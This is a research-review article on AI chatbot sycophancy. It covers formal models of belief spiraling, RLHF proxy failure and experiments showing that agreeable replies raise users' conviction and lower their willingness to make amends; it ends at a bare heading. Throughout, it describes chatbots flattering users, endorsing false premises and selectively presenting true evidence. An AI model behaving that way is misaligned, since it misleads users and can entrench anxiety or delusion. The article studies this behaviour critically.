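# When AI agreement reinforces harmful user patterns across repeated interactions

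## How agreement could reinforce a harmful pattern

In research on artificial intelligence, sycophancy means the tendency of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to agree with, validate or flatter a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. In ordinary English the word implies that the flatterer hopes to gain something, but researchers on chatbots mostly drop that implication. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the deliberate manoeuvring of a human flatterer with a pattern that emerges from a model's training data, training objectives and design.

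People bring chatbots the same worry, quarrel or theory repeatedly, and repeated agreement might strengthen a harmful pattern, a recurring way of thinking or acting that leaves the person worse off over time. Such patterns can include avoidance, compulsive reassurance-seeking, dwelling on a grievance or building a false belief. Early studies mostly focused on single answers, testing whether a model would abandon a correct answer when a user objected.

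Suppose a woman's partner sends her short messages in the evening, such as "ok" or "home late". Every evening she pastes them into a chatbot and asks whether he is angry with her, and the chatbot says her worry is reasonable. She feels better, but she asks again the next evening. This example is invented, but *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a patient who uploaded screenshots of her text conversations and asked ChatGPT whether a new partner was losing interest.

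### Forms of sycophancy

Researchers do not agree on what "sycophancy" covers. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours they studied by whether a reply favours the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. Open agreement with a checkable error appeared in 44 of the papers, and only one dealt with unspoken deference to a user's abilities or character. The paper also surveyed 106 experts, and 94% of them considered sycophancy a significant problem, but they differed widely over which behaviours qualify. They recognised favouring a user's position as sycophantic whether it was open or subtle, but on average they rated subtle deference to the person, such as leaving out feedback that might hurt, close to neutral. Much of what happens in the woman's evening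 chats falls in this disputed area.

In the plainest form of agreement, the AI confirms a false claim. Du and colleagues give the example of a user who says Sydney is the capital of Australia and an AI that agrees. The same thing would happen to the woman if she wrote that short messages always mean anger and the AI confirmed it.

A reply can also endorse an action. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. One poster had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park after finding no bins. The human verdict was that the poster had behaved badly, but a reply from OpenAI's GPT-4o described the intention to clean up as "commendable". For the woman, the equivalent would be a reply that supports a plan to ignore her partner's calls until he apologises.

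Accepting a framing is harder to spot, because the reply never asserts anything false. Cheng and colleagues quote a longboarder who had fallen badly, had nearly been hit by a car and wanted to become more fearless. GPT-4o offered strategies for fearlessness without mentioning that the fear might be sensible. Similarly, a list of tips for calming an angry partner takes his anger as given. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) call this "premise endorsement" in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*.

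Finally, a reply can flatter the person. If it praises the woman as unusually perceptive about other people's moods, it gives her a reason to trust her next suspicion too.

A developer could remove one of these forms and leave another in place, so they need separate treatment. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found that sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement correspond to distinct directions in a model's internal activity. The researchers could strengthen or suppress each one without affecting the others.

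Agreeing with the woman's worry would be correct if the worry were well founded, for example because her partner had shouted at her that morning. Li and colleagues therefore call a reply sycophantic only if it meets three conditions: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a preference; the reply shifts towards the cue; and the shift damages the reply's accuracy, its scrutiny of premises or its coverage of relevant alternatives. Calling the worry reasonable would meet the third condition if the reply left out the many ordinary explanations for a short message.

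Often nobody in the conversation knows the truth, but one can still test for sycophancy by comparing a model's answers with and without the user's opinion. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) ask a model the same neutral question 30 times to establish its usual stance, then ask again with the user stating the opposite preference. Because the user offers no new argument, a reversal can only be a response to the preference. One could test the woman's chatbot similarly by submitting her partner's messages once without comment and once with a statement of her fear.

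### Acknowledging a feeling, endorsing a conclusion

The word "reasonable" in the chatbot's reply could mean that anxiety is an understandable response to a curt message from someone she loves, or that the message is good evidence that the sender is angry. Only the second meaning is affirmation in the sense used here, which is active endorsement of a user's views, actions or self-image.

Therapists routinely distinguish between validating people's feelings and agreeing with them. Validation shows that one understands their feelings even while disagreeing, according to Harvard Health Publishing's *Validation*, and does not mean condoning behaviour or offering misplaced reassurance. It is central to dialectical behaviour therapy, a talking therapy for people with very intense emotions. *Emotion Regulation in Schema Therapy and Dialectical Behavior Therapy* (Fassbinder, Schweiger and colleagues,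 2016) reports that patients who received only problem-solving felt invalidated and often dropped out, while those who received only acceptance found that their problems did not change. The therapy therefore combines validation with training in skills that include checking reality.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, apply the distinction to chatbots. In their example, a team lead is frustrated by a colleague's missed deadline, suspects the delay was deliberate and wants help drafting a complaint. One reply might explain that a missed deadline does not prove intent but ignore the frustration. Another might acknowledge the frustration but agree, without evidence, that the delay was deliberate. Pulipaka and colleagues score these failures on separate scales. They object to tests that count any acknowledgement of feeling as a fault, arguing that these push developers towards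 cold, dismissive models.

The objection is relevant to the work of Cheng and colleagues, who count emotional validation, meaning reassurance and empathy without critique, as a sycophantic behaviour. In one of their examples, which is close to the woman's case, a user asked how not to overthink when people don't text back. GPT-4o called the anxiety understandable and the wish for reassurance natural. The human answer suggested remembering times when the user couldn't reply either, which offers another explanation for the silence.

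Acknowledgement may do harm even without endorsement, though Pulipaka and colleagues are right that the two need separate scores. Palo Alto University's *Validation in DBT* advises clinicians not to validate immediately after a problem behaviour, because doing so could maintain the behaviour. If the woman has just gone through her partner's messages for the tenth evening in a row, even a purely sympathetic reply might reward the checking.

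### Relief, repetition and lost practice

People who seek support want help coping with distress, but people who seek reassurance excessively want what *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* defines as an increased "sense of certainty of safety from harm". The woman wants to know that he is not angry, which a chatbot cannot establish from two words.

Her habit could grow through negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour becomes more likely because it removes something unpleasant. Reassurance lowers anxiety and so makes the next request more likely, as *A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders* explains, and many people then begin to doubt the reassurance and ask for more. In obsessive-compulsive disorder, according to *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, the relief wears off, and in the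 long run the reassurance keeps people from discovering that the feared event does not happen.

That discovery depends on a mismatch between what a person predicts and what happens. Had the woman put her phone away, her partner might have come home tired but friendly, and she would have learned that a short message doesn't always mean he is angry. If a reply settles the question at seven o'clock, her prediction is weaker by the time he comes home, and his behavior has less to contradict. She also gets less practice at tolerating doubt. *Mechanistic Non-Response After Psychotherapy for Anxiety Disorders* describes intolerance of uncertainty as difficulty bearing the possibility of a bad event, even an improbable one. An accurate estimate that he is probably not angry may not help a person with that difficulty much, because it leaves open the possibility that he is.

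A sister or a friend would eventually get tired of answering the same question. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, argue that such limits are useful. They say that how much discomfort remains after an answer depends on how fast it comes, how fully it settles the doubt, how closely it fits the particular fear, how much effort it takes to get and how often the person can get it again. A chatbot answers quickly, with little effort from the user, and can be asked again endlessly. They add that a sycophantic reply may adopt the user's sense of threat while soothing her, so that she feels better but still believes something is wrong.

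All of this is hypothesis for chatbots. Zaboski and colleagues state that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens this kind of learning. *The comfort paradox in emotional AI*, also a theoretical article, argues that effortless relief may lower the threshold at which people become anxious. Du and colleagues only propose that constant affirmation leaves users less practised at facing discomfort and disagreement. The opposite outcome is also possible, since a calmer woman might sleep better and raise the subject kindly at breakfast.

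Blaming agreement for whatever harm occurs is also complicated, because a truthful reply that he is probably just busy isn't sycophantic, yet it would still bring relief and could keep her asking.

### The conversation loop and the training loop

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes bidirectional belief amplification, a feedback loop in which a user's beliefs and a chatbot's replies shape each other. A language model generates each reply from the conversation so far, including what the user has written. On Monday the woman asks whether he might be angry, and the chatbot treats this as a reasonable thing to think. By Thursday, influenced by that reply, she writes that he has been angry all week, and a reply that builds on her words treats his anger as a fact.

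The loop can continue after a chat ends. Some products store earlier conversations and feed them into later ones. Even when the product stores nothing, the woman remembers the conversation, and she states the same idea more firmly in the next chat.

A slower loop runs through the way companies train their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, developers first collect human judgements, typically by asking people to choose between two replies to the same prompt. They use these choices to train a preference model, a separate model that scores replies to a prompt. In the standard version, the predicted probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the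 recorded choices as well as possible. The developers then score the chatbot's replies with the preference model and adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely.

This procedure includes no instruction to agree, but the people choosing between replies can introduce a preference for agreement. Dohnány and colleagues point out that people favour information that fits their existing beliefs and reasoning that leads to comforting conclusions, so a model may learn to validate users because validation feels good to the people rating it. They treat this as a case of proxy failure, in which a system optimises a simple measure, such as a thumbs-up, in place of something much harder to measure, such as a user's long-term wellbeing. Suppose the woman sees two replies, one that calls her worry reasonable and one that asks what else could explain the messages, and she picks the first because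 it is comforting. Her choice reflects how she felt that evening and gives no information about how she is doing a month later. Measures of engagement, such as return visits or conversation length, could mislead in the same way if they guided training or product decisions, since her nightly returns would look like success.

Most specialists surveyed by Ye and colleagues accept some version of this explanation. In the survey, 89% agreed that RLHF or preference learning is the primary cause of sycophancy, and 75% agreed that users prefer sycophantic replies. These results are informed opinion, so the causal claim still needs evidence from training itself.

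Either loop could exist without the other. The conversation loop can run within a single evening and needs no retraining. The training loop runs only when a company updates a model, but the update also affects people who never rated a reply. It could make models steadily more agreeable without making any particular user worse. Where both loops operate, training determines how readily the model agrees with the woman on her first evening.

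### Four tests for the evidence

The evidence on these questions comes from formal models, single-conversation experiments, trials lasting weeks, records of real chats, clinical research and studies of training. Four tests help judge how far any of it supports the claim that agreement reinforces harmful patterns.

Agreement can reinforce a harmful pattern only if some effect lasts until the next occasion. A user may feel more certain just after an agreeable chat but have forgotten it by morning.

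An effect compounds if each further exposure adds to it. If users of an agreeable chatbot are slightly more anxious than others after one week, and the gap is the same after three, the effect has persisted but has not compounded. A stable effect gives no reason to expect that a year of use will be worse than a month.

To see whether the chatbot's agreement affects the woman's life outside the chat, relevant outcomes would include how she treats her partner, whether she can let a message go without analyzing it, and whether she still talks to friends about him. Ratings of how understanding the chatbot seemed do not show these effects.

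An apparent effect of agreement could instead come from warmth or heavy use. Warmth is difficult to separate from agreement. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating sycophancy, raises the possibility that the qualities that make an AI feel warm and understanding also make it sycophantic. Experimenters can partly separate the two by holding tone constant. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one, which presents several perspectives without taking a side, and a challenging one, which questions the user's views and offers counterarguments. All three had the same instructions on tone, formatting and style. The neutral AI is essential because if an experiment compared only agreement with challenge, a difference could mean either that agreement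 did harm or that challenge did good.

Heavy use is also hard to interpret because anxious people may turn to chatbots more often, in which case their anxiety would explain their use rather than the reverse. Randomly assigning people to conditions addresses much of this problem, but counting their hours of use does not. Zaboski and colleagues also consider hours a poor guide because an hour of drafting emails serves a quite different function from an hour of asking whether someone is angry.

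Several results use Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread. If people rate their worry from 1 to 7 and the standard deviation is 1.5 points, a d of 0.2 is a difference of 0.3 points. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means the average person in the higher group scores above about 58% of the lower group, so the groups overlap heavily.

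The correlation r measures how closely two quantities move together on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0.1 considered small and 0.3 medium. Its square is the share of variation they have in common in a straight-line relationship, so an r of 0.3 corresponds to 9%. Researchers cannot tell from a correlation between chatbot use and anxiety which came first. They also need repeated measurements, not a single d, to tell whether an effect is compounding, because a d of 0.2 in the third week could be the latest point of a steady climb or what remains of a jump on the first day.

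## Formal models of the feedback between user and chatbot

Formal models let researchers study compounding without waiting months for data. A researcher represents the user and the chatbot with a few explicit rules, changes one of them, such as how often the chatbot flatters, and works out what happens to the user's beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models "delusional spiraling", in which people grow confident in outlandish beliefs over long chatbot conversations. The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, who holds each belief with some degree of confidence, or credence, and revises it by Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for how far evidence should move a belief. If even an ideal Bayesian can spiral, careless thinking is not necessary for spiraling to occur.

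### One round of conversation

The model concerns a single fact, H, which is either 0 or 1. In Chandra and colleagues' example, 0 means that vaccines are dangerous and 1 means that they are safe. In the simulations, the true value is 1.

Each round has four steps. First, the user voices an opinion, which the model draws at random according to her credence. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are safe, she has a 70% chance of saying so and otherwise voices doubt. Second, the bot privately looks at k pieces of evidence (two in the simulations), such as a study that finds no link between vaccines and autism and a news report of a severe allergic reaction. Third, the bot replies. With probability π, it sycophantically picks the claim that will most raise her credence in the opinion she just voiced. Otherwise, it truthfully reports one of the pieces of evidence, chosen at random. Finally, the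 user updates her credence, which carries over to the next round.

The bot validates the user's view as readily when it is true as when it is false, and does not aim to convince her of anything in particular. Any drift towards a false belief comes from the feedback loop, in which her credence affects what she says, what she says affects the bot's reply, and the reply affects her next credence.

The evidence in the simulations is weak. Each piece points to the true view with probability 3/5 and to the false view with probability 2/5, whichever view is true. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence for a view multiplies the user's odds on that view by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5, and a piece against it divides them by 1.5. A user who starts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1, and one piece of evidence for the view takes her to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. After n more confirmations than contradictions, her odds are 1.5ⁿ to 1.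 Eleven net confirmations bring her to 98.9% and twelve to 99.2%.

This arithmetic describes a user who believes the bot is impartial, whom Chandra and colleagues call naive. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and counted those in which she ever became 99% confident of the false view. When the bot could fabricate evidence, the share of such conversations rose from close to zero at π = 0 to one half at π = 1, and was significantly above the impartial baseline even at π = 0.1. At π = 1 no information about the world reaches her, so her early statements determine which view she ends up certain of.

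To separate the effect of flattery from that of false evidence, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that made up evidence at random, regardless of what the user had said. This bot misled some users too, but fewer than the sycophantic bot did at every level of π above zero. Its errors pointed in both directions and partly cancelled out, whereas sycophantic errors follow the user's current leaning.

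### Why true statements are enough

Chandra and colleagues tested one remedy by simulating a bot that could report only true evidence but still chose which piece to report. Fewer users spiralled, but the rate still rose with π and was again significantly above the baseline at π = 0.1.

They report this as a simulation result, but a short calculation from their parameters explains it. A bot that never lies and always selects (π = 1) shows the user evidence for the view she voices whenever it has any. At least one of its two pieces of evidence favours the false view with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, and at least one favours the true view with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. If the user voices the false view, the bot therefore supports her in 64% of rounds and contradicts her in 36%. Counting each piece of evidence she sees as one step, she moves an average of 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 steps per round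 towards the false view. If she voices the true view, she moves an average of 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68 steps per round towards the true one.

Let q be her credence in the false view, which is also how often she voices it. Her expected movement towards the false view in a round is then

0.28q − 0.68(1 − q) = 0.96q − 0.68,

which is positive once q exceeds about 71%.

A user who is 50% confident in the false view moves towards the truth by 0.2 steps a round on average, the same as with an impartial bot. Most users therefore learn the truth, and those who already lean towards it learn faster than they would from an impartial bot. But if a user at 50% sees three more misleading pieces of evidence than accurate ones, her confidence in the false view rises to 77%, and beyond that point the average reply raises it further. If the conversation never ended, about 15% of users who start at 50% would at some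 point reach 99% confidence in the false view, compared with under 1% for an impartial bot. A limit of 100 rounds would lower both figures somewhat.

The same calculation gives a tipping point for bots that flatter only some of the time:

| Share of replies that are sycophantic (π) | Tipping point, fabricating bot | Tipping point, selective bot |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 73% | none |
| 50% | 60% | 92% |
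| 70% | 54% | 80% |
| 100% | 50% | 71% |

When fewer than about 42% of a selective bot's replies are sycophantic, there is no tipping point, and the evidence pulls the user back towards the truth on average, however wrong she is. Spirals are still more common than with an impartial bot, because the pull is weaker and a run of misleading evidence moves her further from the truth. Factual accuracy therefore protects the user in this model, and the protection is large at moderate levels of sycophancy.

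### Warning the user

The other remedy Chandra and colleagues tested is telling users about sycophancy. Their informed user knows how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies but doesn't know π, how often the bot replies this way. She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then infers both π and the fact in question from the replies. If the bot agrees with her suspiciously often, she gives its evidence less weight.

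This lowered the rate of spirals at every value of π. With a fabricating bot, the rate stayed significantly above the baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5, and declined from 0.6 upwards, where the flattery becomes easy to detect. But a user who correctly concludes that her bot is unreliable learns almost nothing from it and ends up near 50%.

Informed users did worse with a bot that selected among true facts than with one that fabricated them. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection is harder to detect statistically, and their parameters support this. An impartial bot supports the user's stated opinion 60% of the time if the opinion is true and 40% if it is false. A bot that always fabricates supports it 100% of the time in both cases, so the user soon detects the bias. A bot that always selects supports it 84% of the time if it is true and 64% if it is false, so the user needs far more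 rounds to distinguish this bot from an impartial one.

The risk that remains for an informed user is small, though. By Ville's inequality, a Bayesian who starts at 50%, and whose assumptions about her source are right on average, will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99, whatever strategy the bot uses. For the informed user, this limit holds on average across the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. The high rates occur for the naive user, who calculates perfectly from a wrong assumption about the bot. The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title covers both users, although their risks differ greatly.

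Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter at scale, citing a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. This argument is fair if it counts only the cases beyond those an impartial source would cause, since such a source also misleads a few people by chance. Warnings may also work less well on people than on simulated users. Chandra and colleagues say that in two widely reported cases, men kept spiralling after they began to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy.

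### Examples drawn from the user's own guess

The bot in this model searches for the most validating reply. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show that a milder form of sycophancy is enough. Their chatbot assumes the user's hypothesis is true and produces an example that would be typical if it were. If a user suspects that a colleague dislikes her, the chatbot might list common signs of dislike at work.

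In one formal model, a user sees some initial data, assigns a probability to each possible hypothesis, and voices one of them, h*, sampled according to those probabilities. An unbiased source ignores h* and draws the next piece of data from the real world, so over many rounds the user converges on the hypothesis closest to the truth. A sycophantic source instead draws the data from the distribution that h* predicts. If the user treats this data as independent evidence, her reasoning is circular, because the data came from her own guess.

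Batista and Griffiths prove that such a source leaves users' credences unchanged on average. The earlier model's probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5 illustrate this. A user with 60% credence in a view voices it 60% of the time, so her chance of receiving supporting evidence is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Support raises her credence to 69.2% and contradiction lowers it to 50%, so her expected credence is still 0.52 × 69.2% + 0.48 × 50% ≈ 60%. But if an individual user keeps asking, her credence moves up and down until it settles near 0% or 100%. Of a thousand users who start at 60%, about 600 would end up almost certain of the view and 400 almost certain of its opposite, regardless of which is true.

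Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to discover the hidden rule, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, they guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received another sequence. One group's chatbot was instructed to offer sequences that fitted their guess, so someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12. Another offered sequences that contradicted the guess but followed the rule, such as 2-8-14. A third offered random even numbers, a fourth praised the participants enthusiastically, and a fifth had no special instructions about sequences or tone.

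Of the participants given random sequences, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those using the chatbot without special instructions. The rate was 8.4% with the chatbot that confirmed guesses and 14.1% with the one that disconfirmed them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Confidence rose by 5.4 points with the chatbot without special instructions and by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 points with random sequences. The difference in confidence between the confirming and disconfirming groups was large (Cohen's d = 1.04).

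The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than praise. The group with the praising chatbot found the rule 11.8% of the time, twice as often as the group with the ordinary chatbot, but with about a hundred people in each group, the difference is only a few people. The ordinary chatbot may not have been sycophantic in the usual sense. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may have treated a stated guess as a request for verification and so offered examples that fit. The task took about five minutes, and participants had little at stake. The experiment supports the mechanism over three rounds, on a question about which people had no prior feelings.

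### Amplification in simulated chats

Both models so far describe the chatbot's behaviour with a formula. Dohnány and colleagues instead simulated their feedback loop, bidirectional belief amplification, using language models. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played an employee with some degree of paranoia, who opened by saying that colleagues had not invited him to lunch and asking whether they were trying to exclude him. A second copy played the chatbot, with one of six personalities ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Each conversation ran for ten turns, and a third copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

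Across 300 conversations, more paranoia in one party's message predicted more in the other's next message. The coefficient was 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot, controlling for each party's earlier paranoia, the pairing of personalities and the stage of the conversation.

Influence in both directions does not by itself produce runaway growth. Multiplying the two coefficients gives about 0.17, so a small rise in the user's paranoia that passed through the chatbot and back would return at about a sixth of its size. Whether the total grows also depends on how much of its previous paranoia each party carries forward. The simulated employee is also a weak stand-in for a person, because he was a language model of the same kind as the chatbot and may have gone along with suggestions for the same reasons that chatbots are sycophantic. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that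 the simulation can reveal little about human thinking and call many aspects of their proposal speculative. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) later fitted a similar model to real conversations and found that two-way influence described delusional chats better than influence from user to chatbot alone.

Dohnány and colleagues call the phenomenon technological *folie à deux*, after a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that in the classic condition a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone close to them who is not psychotic, and a chatbot cannot be psychotic. Dohnány and colleagues make no strong claim that chatbots hold beliefs, so the objection applies more to the name than to the feedback loop they describe.

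### What happens when the assumptions change

In Chandra and colleagues' model, the user hears only from the chatbot. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) puts simulated users into a social network, where each person's belief also moves towards their friends' beliefs. Ordinary friends did not help, because they shared the same bias and used the same kind of chatbot. The network abandoned the false belief only when a few well-connected people moved steadily towards the truth and ignored the pressure to conform. This result is partly built in, since the model makes these people immune to everyone else's opinion. Still, it suggests that friends protect a user only if they know something the chatbot has not told her. For example, the sister of the woman with the curt text messages could help if she had met the partner that afternoon.

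Whether a model reduces the question to a yes or no also matters. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) models two users estimating a quantity, one leaning high and the other low. The AI has useful information about the true value but slants its message towards each user's leaning. Users who expect this correct for it, and their estimates move closer together. They move apart only if the unexpected part of the slant is more than half the original gap between them. If they begin 10 points apart, the AI would have to slant its advice to each by more than 5 points beyond what they allow for. Naive users, who underestimate the slant, converge less, but many would still converge. In this model, sycophantic advice can leave people better informed than no advice. The model covers only a single piece of advice, so it leaves out the step in which a changed belief produces a more slanted reply.

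Chandra and colleagues also assume that evidence never fades. A reply from the first round still counts in full in the hundredth, so net confirmations keep adding up. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), an earlier paper by the team behind the network study, adds a tendency for the user to return to her usual view. Feedback counteracts this tendency, and its strength is the product of how much the bot echoes the user and how much she likes flattery. If she has no initial leaning, her belief returns to the middle as long as the feedback stays below a threshold. Above the threshold, even a slight tilt grows until it settles at a stable level. With feedback 50% above the threshold, the equations put that level at about 84% confidence. Nobody has measured these quantities in people, so the choice between endless growth and a plateau is still an assumption.

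The outlook is worse if the user voices the false view in every round. In the main model, someone who is 30% worried mentions the worry in only 30% of rounds, but an anxious person may open the chatbot only when she is worried. If the bot is truthful and always selects, the 71% tipping point then disappears. On average, she moves 0.28 steps towards the false view each round, whatever she believes, and would need about 43 rounds to get from 50% to 99%.

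The bot's sycophancy can also change over time. Ghosh and colleagues describe a model by Paul Gallacher in which it rises and falls with the user's satisfaction, which makes spirals develop faster. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows how sycophancy can arise without any preference for agreement. In its model, a company wants its AI to look as reliable as advertised, and users check some of its answers. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best with an AI that shades some answers towards what users already believe. If they check every answer equally often, honesty is still not the best policy, because the AI gains by exaggerating away from what users believe.

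None of these models includes habits or emotions. The woman with the curt text messages could be correctly 95% sure that her partner is not angry and still paste his messages into the chatbot every evening for the relief. The models therefore apply to false beliefs, and perhaps to grievances, much more than to reassurance-seeking or avoidance. Chandra and colleagues call their question narrow and hope that others will extend the approach, for instance to co-rumination, in which friends keep validating each other's negative thoughts.

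They also describe the ideal user as an upper bound on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That holds for someone who trusts the bot and wants to learn as much as possible from it. Real people have other defences, such as forgetting what the chatbot said, getting bored, or keeping their old opinion whatever the evidence. A stubborn user would learn poorly but be hard to lead into a spiral.

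The models show that agreement can strengthen a belief without lies, stupidity or any intention to deceive, and they identify the conditions under which this happens. They cannot show how often it happens, as The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* also points out, although its headline describes a set of simulations as a proof. Estimating the frequency would require knowing how many rounds people spend on one question, how much weight they give each reply and how often real replies are sycophantic. Even the last of these is uncertain. Chandra and colleagues put π, the share of sycophantic replies, at 50% to 70% on the basis of a 2025 test called SycEval. Batista and Griffiths cite the same test but note that the chatbots tested abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. For a selective bot, a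 tipping point first appears at 42%, which is below the 50% to 70% range but well above 14.7%.

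## Experiments with a single conversation

To tell whether the effects of agreement compound, we need to know the effect of a first conversation. Experimenters can measure it by randomly assigning people to chatbots that differ in how readily they agree. The best-known experiments of this kind appear in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often chatbots endorse what users have done, then tested how that endorsement affects people.

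### How often chatbots take the user's side

The researchers put 11,587 prompts to 11 models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and seven open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families. They ran the tests in 2025, so the models are older than those now in use. About 3,000 prompts were general requests for advice. Another 2,000 came from the Reddit forum where readers judge posters' behaviour, and in each case readers had found the poster at fault. The rest were statements about potentially harmful acts, such as falsely claiming to have posted some documents.

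For each model, Cheng and colleagues calculated an action endorsement rate, which is the share of replies that endorsed the user's action among those that explicitly endorsed or rejected it. On general advice, the models' average was 48% higher than the human rate of 39%. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. They endorsed 47% of the harmful acts, for which there were no human answers to compare.

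The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported this as a relative difference, "49 percent more likely than a human". The underlying counts, given in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), fit a difference in percentage points instead. On general advice, the models' endorsement rates ranged from 77% to 94% and averaged about 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than double it. On the Reddit posts, a relative figure is impossible because the human rate is zero. According to Stanford University (2026), the 49% covers these two sets of prompts, and the gaps of 48 points for general advice and 51 for the Reddit posts average between 49 and 50.

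The size of the gap also depends on which replies count. On general advice, 57% to 86% of the models' replies, depending on the model, were neutral or only implicitly supportive, as were 68% of the human answers. The main analysis excludes these replies because human annotators could not reliably tell the neutral ones from the implicitly supportive ones. If every reply counts, the preprint's figures give an explicit endorsement rate of about 25% for the models, roughly twice the 12% for humans.

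The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers kept only posts whose top comment blamed the writer. An ordinary reader would probably side with some of these writers, but Cheng and colleagues report that the result held when they used online crowdworkers' judgements instead.

### Conviction and willingness to make amends

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, recording their planned analyses in advance. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum. In one dilemma, a man shares the news of his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants then read a reply that said either that they were in the wrong or that they were not. The first experiment also varied the reply's tone, and the second varied whether participants believed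 a person or an AI had written it.

In the third experiment, people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns. The conflicts were over things like going to an ex's art show without telling one's partner, or leaving a sibling out of a small party.

All participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising. The table gives the difference, in points on a seven-point scale, between those who received the sycophantic replies and those who received the critical ones.

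| Experiment | People | Conviction of being right | Willingness to repair | Likelihood of returning to the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dilemma, stated source varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, perhaps because people know more about their own quarrels than any chatbot does and may have settled on a view long before the study. The width of the confidence intervals implies that one live chat had a medium effect on how people judged themselves (a Cohen's d of about 0.6 for conviction) and a small effect on what they intended to do (about 0.25 for willingness to repair).

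Participants in the imagined dilemmas also wrote a message to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, although nobody received the messages.

Warmth does not seem to explain these results, since a friendly, informal version of a reply and a machine-like version had similar effects on conviction and willingness to repair. The stated source made no significant difference to these outcomes either. People trusted a reply more when they thought a human had written it, but a sycophantic reply swayed them about as much when they thought it came from an AI.

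People also rated the replies that took their side 9% to 15% higher in quality across the experiments. In the live chat, they trusted the sycophantic AI's competence 8% more and its moral integrity 9% more, and they were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. If they acted on that inclination, one agreeable conversation would make another more likely, which is necessary for the effects to compound.

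In the live chat, the sycophantic AI brought up the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, while the critical AI brought it up much more often. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this narrower focus is one reason people became less willing to make amends. If so, the harm came partly from what the replies left out. For the woman with the curt text messages, a reply might leave out the possibility that her partner had spent the day in meetings.

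### Harm from agreement or benefit from challenge

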